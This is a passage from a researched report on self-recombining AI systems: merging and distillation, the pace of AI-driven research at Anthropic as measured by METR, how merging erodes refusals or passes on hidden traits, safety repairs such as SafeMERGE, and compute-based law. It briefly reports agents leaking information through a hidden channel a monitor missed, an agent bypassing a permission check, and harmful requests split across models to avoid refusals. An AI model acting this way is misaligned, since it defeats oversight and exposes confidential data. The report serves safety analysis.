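Even instant merging would shorten the round by only 0.2% (the table's 2.1 and 2.2 are 2.149 and 2.154 before rounding). The small amount of compute that merging takes is therefore a poor guide to how fast a system could improve, even though it makes the concern sound urgent.

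Without retraining, the models could go through 27 rounds a week, but those rounds could only recombine knowledge already in the parent models, and the gains would probably shrink within days. Rounds that add new information take longer, and some information is especially slow to collect. If the laboratory model needs data on how a battery performs after six months of use, an accelerated test might shorten the wait, but faster processors would not.

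Running many trials at once would improve the result of each round without making the rounds any shorter. With ten times as many processors, the system could retrain ten candidates in the same three days and keep the best, but it would still complete only two rounds a week.

Human review slows the system by a larger proportion as the rest of each round gets faster. If a person takes 24 hours to review each new version, the original system slows from 2.1 rounds a week to 1.6, which a developer might accept. If retraining took a tenth as long, the same review would cut the rate from 12.6 rounds a week to 4.5, and the developer would be much more tempted to drop the review.

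Rounds could also get shorter over time if the system improved its own training software. If every round took 90% as long as the one before, an unlimited number of rounds would fit into ten times the length of the first, or about 33 days. This is the mathematical idea behind the word "singularity". Genewein and colleagues describe the same pattern as hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. A simple version is

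$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x^2}{2}, \qquad x(t) = \frac{1}{1-t/2}$$

Starting at 1, $x$ reaches 2 after one year, 4 after a year and a half, and 8 after a year and nine months. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and $x$ becomes infinite at two years. No real system can do that, because computers need some time to run each round, so growth has to fall behind this curve at some point. The practical question is how far the system has got by then.

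### Arguments for fast and slow growth

I. J. Good argued that growth would be fast because designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. In the terms above, Good thought that $r$ would be above 1 once machines passed the human level.

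Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, gave the argument a more testable form. If AI systems do all the research on AI software, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if doubling the total research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Eth and Davidson considered this plausible on the historical evidence. If they are right, progress could accelerate for a while without any new chips, because adding AI researchers requires only computing time.

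In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes that such growth could last, arguing that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. He gives the example of computer chips. Chip density doubled about every two years for decades, but economists found that by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A growing supply of AI researchers might likewise only keep progress steady. Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, since speeding up most of a process doesn't help much if one slow step remains. The battery tests in the example are one such step.

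Testing might become the slow step. The computer scientist Peter Bentley argued in 2018 that testing time may have to grow exponentially as a system's intelligence increases. If the six-hour test in the example doubled in length every round, it would take eight days by the sixth round, longer than everything else combined. A system could avoid this by testing less, but it would then accept more bad versions. The 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement* is also sceptical.

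Genewein and colleagues add that growth in research or computing does not translate directly into growth in ability. If each new ability takes ten times as much effective computing power as the last, tenfold growth in that power each year produces only one new ability a year. If abilities instead grow in proportion to computing power, they grow exponentially. They cite Thorstad's point that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and note that frictions in real systems usually bend such curves into an S shape.

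The compounding model produces an S-shaped curve if $r$ starts above 1 and later falls below it. The two sides could therefore agree about the next year and still disagree about where growth ends. Early acceleration would fit both Good's argument and an S-shaped curve, so it wouldn't show when growth would slow. Genewein and colleagues think it is unknown when that will happen for AI research.

The sceptics seem to have the better case about systems that mainly recombine their models. Each merge loses some skill and adds no new information, and the steps that do add information take up nearly all of each round's time. The argument for fast growth is much stronger for a system that also invents better training methods, because a method that halves retraining time speeds up every later round.

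### Whether the gains spread

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought that one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind. Hanson replied that a capable AI would depend on a huge amount of content, such as knowledge, skills and specialised tools, which no single project could produce. Developers whose systems could exchange content would therefore do better than those whose systems couldn't. Each advance would spread, and many systems would improve together.

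Model merging partly fits this picture. People publish fine-tuned models, others merge them, and the merged models go into further merges. If the four-model system used a popular open base model, it could merge in specialist models from outside, and outsiders could merge its specialists into their own models if its owner published them.

Models need a common ancestor to merge, which limits how far weights can spread. Skills can still pass from one company's models to another's through distillation, but this is slower and requires access to the teacher model. The content Hanson had in mind would therefore move easily within a family of models but less easily between families.

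Owners can also keep their content to themselves. Hanson's argument is strongest when owners benefit from sharing, but a company far ahead may gain more from secrecy. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic removed evidence from an outside report on its research because the details might help other developers go faster.

### METR's study of Anthropic

That report is the most detailed outside measurement so far of how much AI has sped up AI development. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and assesses the risks they pose. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied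 free use of its models.

METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. The blogger thezvi quotes its conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. As of October 2026, METR thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, although other causes had likely played a large part in late 2025. METR put AI's share at about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

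The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index created by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines scores from many tests into one number so that people can compare models over time. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate depends heavily on which models the analysis includes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data covered three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. According to Infobae, Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer models.

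Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, Bot Mutiny reports. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

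Interviews and surveys were consistent with the estimate but are weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and one person's output is different from a company's progress.

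A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company are compatible. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/12}$$

This equals 2 when $p$ is about 0.55. So AI could be doing 55% of the work 12 times as fast, and the company would still advance only twice as fast because the other 45% would be no faster. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the overall speed-up would be 2.2. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, but progress hasn't risen anywhere near eightfold.

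#### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The agreement let Anthropic remove anything not already public, but METR could disclose the removals and whether important findings depended on the missing parts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it.

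Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement carries some weight because Anthropic has seen all the evidence, but Anthropic is also the company being assessed. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

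#### The objection about computing power

Anthropic also used more computing power over this period, which could explain some of the faster progress, but METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the pace to double. Training compute had been growing before October 2025 too, so the earlier pace METR used for comparison already includes the effect of that growth. To explain the doubling, compute would have had to start growing faster.

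The philosopher Toby Ord made a more specific objection, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls the strongest she has seen. One of the models in the series, Claude Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose the index normally rises by 10 points a year, then rises by 19 in a year. If 5 of those points came from the jump, the underlying rise was 14 points, or 1.4 times the usual one. Ord's estimate is also about 1.4.

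Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. Rodriguez says the unpublished evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. That may be true, but outsiders can't examine that evidence, and the argument is weaker without it. On the public evidence alone, Ord's figure seems about as reasonable as METR's, and both point to some acceleration.

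The study still changed some experts' minds. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and said afterwards that he had been seriously wrong.

Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on test scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in real work. From June to October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, so this finding and the one about Anthropic could both be right. Anthropic might have sped up more than its rivals, or AI might be improving faster on well-specified tasks than on real ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities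 are improving rapidly*, METR's later study of public models, that progress on both kinds of task is also becoming harder to measure.

### Anthropic's own threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters to Anthropic because the company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development.

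In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

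In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

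Anthropic's next assessment, in September, still found no sustained doubling. METR's study came later and included models that finished training in September and October, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold. The company based this on its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and said it was evaluating the implications.

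The sequence shows why it is hard to tie precautions to an exact speed. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3, so nobody could have said which week Anthropic passed 2. If progress is accelerating, a company that waits until it is sure of its speed will start its precautions late.

### What a doubling means for recombination

METR measured the pace of a whole company. People directed the research, mostly using AI as an assistant, and by August Claude was leading only about a quarter of the work, under supervision. In its headline conclusions, METR does not report how much merging, routing or distillation contributed, so the estimate can't be used to determine whether Anthropic combines specialists in its new models.

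A doubling also doesn't determine the value of $r$. Coding assistants could have made research twice as fast once, with later models adding nothing more, and progress would then continue at the new pace. For the gains to compound, progress would have to get faster every year. Rodriguez describes how that might go, with two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks.

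METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it regards even faster acceleration as a significant risk. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in the conclusion.

An experiment to measure the effect of recombination would need to compare a system that recombines and retrains its models with one that only retrains them, using the same people, data and computing power for both. No published experiment appears to have done this for more than a few rounds. In the compounding model, ten rounds would be enough to distinguish an $r$ of 0.9, which gives a total gain of 33 points, from an $r$ of 1.1, which gives 80. At two rounds a week, that would take five weeks.

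## What happens to safety training when models are combined

A system that merged and retrained its models twice a week would keep changing the weights that make those models refuse dangerous requests. Developers fine-tune a model to refuse such requests or to protect private information, much as they fine-tune it to do mathematics. This training changes the weights, and merging can shrink or cancel those changes like any others.

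Suppose refusing depends on a single weight, which safety training has set to 1.0 in the base model. A model refuses reliably as long as this weight stays above 0.6. Fine-tuning lowers it to 0.7 in both the planning model and the laboratory model, so both still pass a test of refusals. If the system adds both changes to the base at full strength, the merged model's weight is 1.0 - 0.3 - 0.3 = 0.4, and it no longer refuses reliably. Averaging the two models would have left the weight at 0.7. Real refusals depend on many weights, but the same problem arises because testing each parent doesn't measure how much more its weights could change before it stopped refusing reliably.

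A merged model can become unsafe in three ways:

- Inheritance: a parent's unsafe behaviour passes to the merged model.
- Weakening: the parents had a restraint, but the merged model has less of it.
- Combination: skills that are harmless separately let the merged model do something harmful.

### Inheriting unsafe behaviour

In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that the merged models inherited unsafe behaviour along with expertise. Later experiments suggest that how much is inherited depends heavily on the other models in the merge.

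Zhou and Rodolà worked with models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. These models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what to do when bored. This effect is called emergent misalignment. The table shows how much of it remained after merging in a 14-billion-weight model.

| Partner's share of the merge | Partner with the same misbehaviour | Harmless partner |
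|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% |
| 25% | 84% | 51% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% |

A second family of models gave similar results. If only one model in the four-model system had a flaw like this, averaging all four would probably remove most of it. But a flaw in the base model, or in records all four trained on, would probably survive. Models that merge well share an ancestor, so shared flaws may be the more serious danger.

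Dilution can also mislead testers. When a harmless partner made up 40% of the merge, the model trained on bad medical advice kept only 10% of its broader misbehaviour but 37% of its harmful medical answers. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two kinds of misbehaviour in 28 settings. The broader kind faded significantly faster in 22 of them, and the narrow kind faded significantly faster in none. A tester who asked only general questions could therefore approve a model that still gave dangerous medical advice.

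These experiments merged adapters, not whole models, and scaled the harmless adapter to match the size of the unsafe one. Without that scaling, one well-behaved adapter removed both kinds of misbehaviour even when it made up only 10% of the merge. Accidental flaws may also be easier to remove than deliberate ones, since Gong and colleagues cite evidence that planted behaviour can survive later safety training.

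### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation doesn't copy a teacher's weights, but it can still pass on the teacher's traits, sometimes through data that never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues first showed this in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their experiment:

1. Give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
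2. Have it do something unrelated, such as continuing lists of numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student model on the teacher's answers.
4. Ask the student questions related to the trait.

The lists contain only numbers, such as 845, 778 and 982, yet the student sometimes becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Someone who checked every list before training would find nothing about cats to remove.

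*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a test closer to what a self-recombining system might do. The researchers fine-tuned a model on records of AI agents using tools under harmless instructions, then put it in situations where it could leak information. It leaked information 15.5% of the time after training on records from Google's Gemini and 11.0% after training on records from Claude, compared with a baseline of 4.6%. Both sets of records came from the same tasks and instructions, so the difference between the two results presumably reflects how Gemini and Claude work. The rise above the baseline could have another cause, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's restraints. The researchers also tested for blackmail, which stayed at or near zero.

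One proposed explanation is that a trait corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers pushed a teacher's activity in the "cat" direction while it wrote unrelated data. Students trained on that data named cats about 20 times as often as the original model did. Removing the direction from the training data prevented the effect.

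Testing a student model for its teacher's known flaw may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a different trait from the one its teacher had, sometimes more strongly than it picks up the original trait.

Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, as they do in the four-model system. Ma and colleagues considered a shared origin critical for stable distillation from several teachers. A shared origin therefore seems to help both skills and hidden traits transfer.

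Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common way of training adapters. If that is right, a system that retrained all of a model's weights might avoid the problem. But some of the clearest results come from OpenAI models, and outsiders can't easily check the explanation there because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

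### Weakening restraints

Fine-tuning a model for a specialty can make it less safe before it is merged. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama-2 on ordinary school mathematics. The share of harmful answers it gave to one set of dangerous requests rose from 5.0% to 27.8%.

Merging can weaken restraints further. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged base models with versions that developers had tuned to be helpful and safe. The merged models were less overconfident than the tuned ones, as intended, and some were also more accurate than either parent. But the safety tests gave mixed results, shown here for Gemma-3 (12 billion weights) and Qwen-2.5 (7 billion). A higher toxicity score is safer, while a higher hazardous knowledge score means the model knows more about dangerous subjects.

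| Share of tuned model | Gemma: toxicity safety | Gemma: hazardous knowledge | Qwen: toxicity safety | Qwen: hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% (tuned model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Mixing in 10% of the base model removed about two-thirds of the gain in toxicity safety that tuning had given Gemma, and all of Qwen's gain. Gemma's skills hardly changed. In the paper's main set of merges, its score for following instructions fell from 77.1 to 76.2 at the same proportion. A developer who tested only skills would probably not have noticed the loss of safety.

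Hazardous knowledge stayed at roughly 60% to 62% across the Qwen merges. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that merging does not release dangerous abilities significantly beyond those of the base model. They also argue that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their results don't fully support this second claim, because every Qwen merge scored slightly below the base model on toxicity safety. The differences are at most 2.5 points and may be noise, but they are a reason to test the claim rather than assume it.

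The experiment also says little about merging different specialists. A tuned model is its base model plus one set of changes, so merging the two mostly just shrinks those changes:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_0+\tau) = \theta_0 + \lambda\tau$$

$\lambda$ is the tuned model's share and $\tau$ is its task vector. The formula is only approximate for the paper's main method, which interpolates along a curve. No second specialist contributes changes that could add to or conflict with the first's, and neither parent has a professional skill that the other lacks. The knowledge test covers questions about dangerous subjects, but the worry about combined specialists is that they could carry out a whole harmful project. Unchanged knowledge is only partly reassuring if restraint falls, because the model would be more willing to use what it knows.

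The equation suggests that the timing of safety training matters. If developers train the base model before making the four copies, the restraint is part of $\theta_0$ and averaging does not shrink it, though each specialist's own training can still weaken it. If only one of the four specialists gets safety training, a plain average keeps a quarter of the change. In the Gemma and Qwen experiments, keeping even nine-tenths of the change did not preserve most of the benefit.

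A restraint that all the parent models share should survive better, judging by how well shared misbehaviour survived in Zhou and Rodolà's tests. However, they did not test refusals, and small losses could compound over repeated merges. If each merge kept 92% of a restraint, ten merges would leave about 43% of it.

Merging two kinds of safety training can also damage one of them. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a 1-billion-weight model to judge how harmful a request is and another to refuse attempts to trick it. Across four merging methods, the merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the attacks, but their accuracy at judging harm was at most 12.9%. They refused broadly without recognising what was dangerous, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed the damage. The researchers link this damage to a large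 difference in size between the two task vectors. It is unclear whether the same would happen in larger models.

### Harm from combined skills

Song and Zheng warn in their survey that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of its parents did, and that parts that are harmless individually can create a vulnerability together. The simplest case is a harmful project that needs several skills, when no single parent has them all but the merged model does.

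Suppose a dangerous project has a planning stage and a laboratory stage. One model succeeds at planning 90% of the time and at laboratory work 10% of the time, and a second model has the opposite strengths. If the stages are independent, each model alone completes the project 9% of the time. A model merged from the two that succeeds at each stage 80% of the time is worse than the specialist at either stage, but it completes the project 64% of the time. Someone who tested only the two original models would underestimate the risk by a factor of about seven.

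The direct evidence that merging combines skills comes from harmless tasks, such as the gain from merging mathematics and programming adapters. Nothing about that result depends on the tasks being harmless, so merging might also combine dangerous skills, but the result does not measure this.

Zhou and Rodolà's merged activation oracles show that merging has limits. The oracles had to uncover a secret word that another model had learned to hide. The parent oracles succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% to 12.6% for the merged oracles and 23.7% for the jointly trained one. Joint training changed the oracle's weights mostly in ways that no weighted combination of the parents' changes could reproduce.

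That is reassuring about a single merge, but less so about a system that retrains each merged model, because retraining could add what the merge could not.

Routing can combine models' skills without changing any weights. If the system gives the planning model a request for a schedule and the laboratory model a request for a procedure, each request may look harmless on its own and not trigger a refusal. Repeated interaction can also produce new behaviour. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which repeated feedback on their tasks led agents with fixed weights to develop a hidden way of communicating. The agents used it to leak confidential information despite explicit rules against this and a monitor that read their messages. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed the problem.

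### When selection favours the unsafe version

A system that produces many merged models keeps the ones its evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator measures only how many tasks a model completes, it may favour models that ignore restraints. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check. If the bypass helps the agent finish its work, an evaluator that overlooks permissions will prefer that version. They measure the effect of selection on risk as

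$$\Delta_{\text{sel}} = \sum_k p_k r_k - \sum_k q_k r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the rate at which candidate $k$ takes harmful actions, $q_k$ is its share of the proposals, and $p_k$ is its share after selection. Suppose the system proposes two candidates with harmful-action rates of 0.10 and 0.30, which average 0.20. If the system always keeps the more harmful candidate, selection adds 0.10 to that average. Choosing at random would add nothing on average, and always keeping the safer candidate would subtract 0.10.

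Selection can make an uncommon unsafe behaviour common, even though it does not create the behaviour. The selected version becomes a parent in the next round, so the next candidates may start with an average risk closer to 0.30 than to 0.20.

The Gemma results show how this could happen without any cheating. Among the two parents and the nine merges between them, a merge with 40% of the tuned model scored highest on MMLU-Pro, the harder general-knowledge test, with 44.3 compared with 39.8 for the tuned model. If the safety tests used the same merges, this one scored 43.3 on toxicity, where higher is safer, while the average for all 11 models was about 51. Choosing by general knowledge alone would therefore have lowered the safety score by about eight points compared with choosing at random, and by 43 points compared with keeping the tuned model.

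A broader evaluator would have rejected that merge because it was much worse at following instructions, scoring 40.7 against the tuned model's 77.1. The merge with 90% of the tuned model would have been harder to reject because it was slightly better at general knowledge and almost as good at following instructions. But it had lost much of its toxicity safety, which only a safety test would have clearly shown.

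### Repairing safety after training

Djuhera and colleagues propose SafeMERGE, which uses merging to restore the restraint that fine-tuning has worn away. It needs a second adapter, trained on safe answers to harmful requests, and works through the model one layer at a time:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from those of the version its developers tuned to be safe. The difference represents what safety tuning changed in that layer.
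2. Calculate how closely the specialist's own change lines up with that difference. The measure is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
3. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, blend the specialist's layer with the matching layer of the safety adapter. Otherwise, leave the layer alone.

The blended change to the layer is

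$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{specialist}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

A threshold of 0.65 and an $\alpha$ of 0.7 gave the best balance for one model. With these settings, a layer with a similarity of 0.5 would become 70% specialist and 30% safety adapter, while a layer at 0.8 would stay unchanged. The table shows the results for four models fine-tuned on school mathematics.

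| Model | Harmful answers, original | After fine-tuning | After SafeMERGE | Mathematics, before and after SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4% → 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% → 78.5% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% → 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% → 78.4% |

Three of the four models ended up safer than before their mathematics training, and none lost much skill. An automated judge scored harmfulness, and a second judge's scores showed the same trends.

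Djuhera and colleagues got much better results when they chose layers by the direction of the change rather than its size. Choosing by size lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy in mathematics to 42.1% and still left 17.4% of its answers harmful. Merging by a simple weighted average was also more reliable than TIES-Merging, which failed on most of the models.

The method takes little computing power. Developers can train the safety adapter on at most a few thousand examples and reuse it for other specialist models, and the merge runs on an ordinary processor without further training. They need the weights of both the base model and its safety-tuned version. They have to choose the threshold, which worked best between about 0.6 and 0.8, and test the result.

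Other repairs are similar. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues add a specialist's changes to those from safety training, and report safer specialists that remain useful. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes a method that limits how far a merge can move from a safety-trained model. In its examples, ordinary merging sometimes produced borderline answers that a toxicity filter would have let through. The constrained merge stayed closer to the safety-trained model without copying its blanket refusals to discuss subjects such as protest.

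SafeMERGE's tests covered single fine-tuned models, not merges of several specialists. If a system kept recombining its models, the next merge could weaken the repair, so the system might have to repeat both the repair and the safety tests every round. Gong and colleagues consider it an open question whether protections built into one version survive a long sequence of different updates. Restoring a refusal also leaves the model's combined skills in place, so anyone who got past the refusal could still use them.

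## Laws that count training computation

A developer can have a legal duty to repeat its safety tests after a merge only if the law covers the model. In the European Union, California and New York, coverage depends largely on training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). Merging can change what a model does while using almost no computation, so a law based on training compute may not account for the change.

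### Why legislators chose compute

Training compute rises with both the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. For many language models, a good approximation is

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. As the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain, developers can estimate this number fairly easily. They can also do so in advance, because they have to reserve computing power before a large training run begins. The Commission considers compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but the most suitable one at present.

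The EU has two thresholds. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and can produce language, or images or video from text. Its developer must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and could cause harm on a large scale. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. California and New York each use a single threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

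### The compute behind the four-model system

Suppose the base model in the four-model example trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | 6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Merging four specialists once | 12 × 70 billion weights | $8.4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Scoring 1,000 candidate merges in an evolutionary search | 1,000 × 1 million tokens × 2 × 70 billion weights | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ |

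Merging takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition per weight for each of the four models. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, compared with six for training on one. The whole search therefore uses about 0.002% as much compute as pretraining. Testing candidates on a sample of questions, as in *Model Merging*, can reduce that compute by a factor of up to 50.

At the processor speed in one of the Commission's examples, pretraining would keep a single high-end processor busy for 3.5 million hours. The search would take 79 hours, and the arithmetic for one merge less than a hundredth of a second. (A real merge takes longer because the computer has to read and write the weights.)

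The base model is below the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold. If its developer counts the shared pretraining once, the merged model's total is $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ plus the compute used to fine-tune the specialists. If the developer instead adds up the totals of all four parents, the pretraining counts four times and the same model's total is at least $2.5 \times 10^{25}$, well above the threshold. Neither total comes close to $10^{26}$.

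Heavy fine-tuning could take the system past the EU threshold even if the base model counts only once. The developer can use $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP before reaching it, or about 15% of the pretraining compute for each specialist. This is realistic, because some developers now use as much compute after pretraining as during it.

### How the EU counts combined models

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they set out how it intends to enforce the Act. Under the guidelines, when a developer merges or averages weights, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the new model's total. They do not specify whether the compute used to train a base model shared by the parent models counts once or once for each parent.

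Counting the shared pretraining once seems the better reading, because the general rule is to include all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the pretraining happened only once. Adding up the parents' totals would also give absurd results over repeated merges. If each round merged two models from the round before, the total would double every round and pass $10^{26}$ after four rounds, even with no further training. Adding the totals would make sense for four models pretrained separately, because their developers would have used that much compute.

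It is less clear whether compute used to search for a good merge counts. Compute for "purely diagnostic" tests does not, but the tests in an evolutionary search determine which model the system keeps, so they help to improve the model. In a similar case, where a developer generates 100 private training examples and uses only the best ten, the guidelines count the compute for all 100. The question hardly matters for the four-model system, because it would take more than 26,000 searches to use up the remaining $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or about 250 years at two searches a week.

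The rule on distillation could make a much larger difference. Compute used to train the teachers does not count towards the student's total, but compute used to generate private training data does. Suppose each of the four specialists took $10^{24}$ FLOP to fine-tune. Merging them gives a total of $1.03 \times 10^{25}$, just over the threshold. If the developer instead distils them into a fresh copy of the base, using 10 billion tokens of their answers, the total is about $6.31 \times 10^{24}$. The student could gain most of the specialists' knowledge and stay well below the threshold.

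However, the guidelines treat everything a developer makes from one pretraining run as versions of the same model. The specialists and the student would then be one model, whose total might include all of their training. But the exclusion for teachers applies even when the teacher and the student count as the same model, which supports the lower total. The guidelines include no example like this. Developers that publish their methods seem to prefer distillation, so how to count it may matter more in practice than the rule on merging.

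The guidelines also don't explain how to count a system that routes requests among several separately pretrained models. If four models each took $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, each would be below the threshold, but a model merged from them would be above it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft guidelines in which the Commission tries to close a similar gap elsewhere in the Act. Regulators would assess a system split into several parts as a whole, to prevent developers from avoiding the rules. But those draft guidelines cover systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring or law enforcement, and don't apply to the compute threshold.

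### How California and New York count

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also interprets the threshold as cumulative.

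The definition does not mention merging. A merge could well be a material modification, but its own computation is negligible. It is unclear how to count the parents' computation, because the definition refers to "a preceding foundation model" in the singular and a merged model has several. If every parent's total counted in full, merging 16 specialists fine-tuned from the example's base model would be enough to pass $10^{26}$ operations. If the shared base counted only once, the total would stay far below that unless the fine-tuning took an enormous amount of compute.

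New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amended version in March 2026. The amendment uses California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

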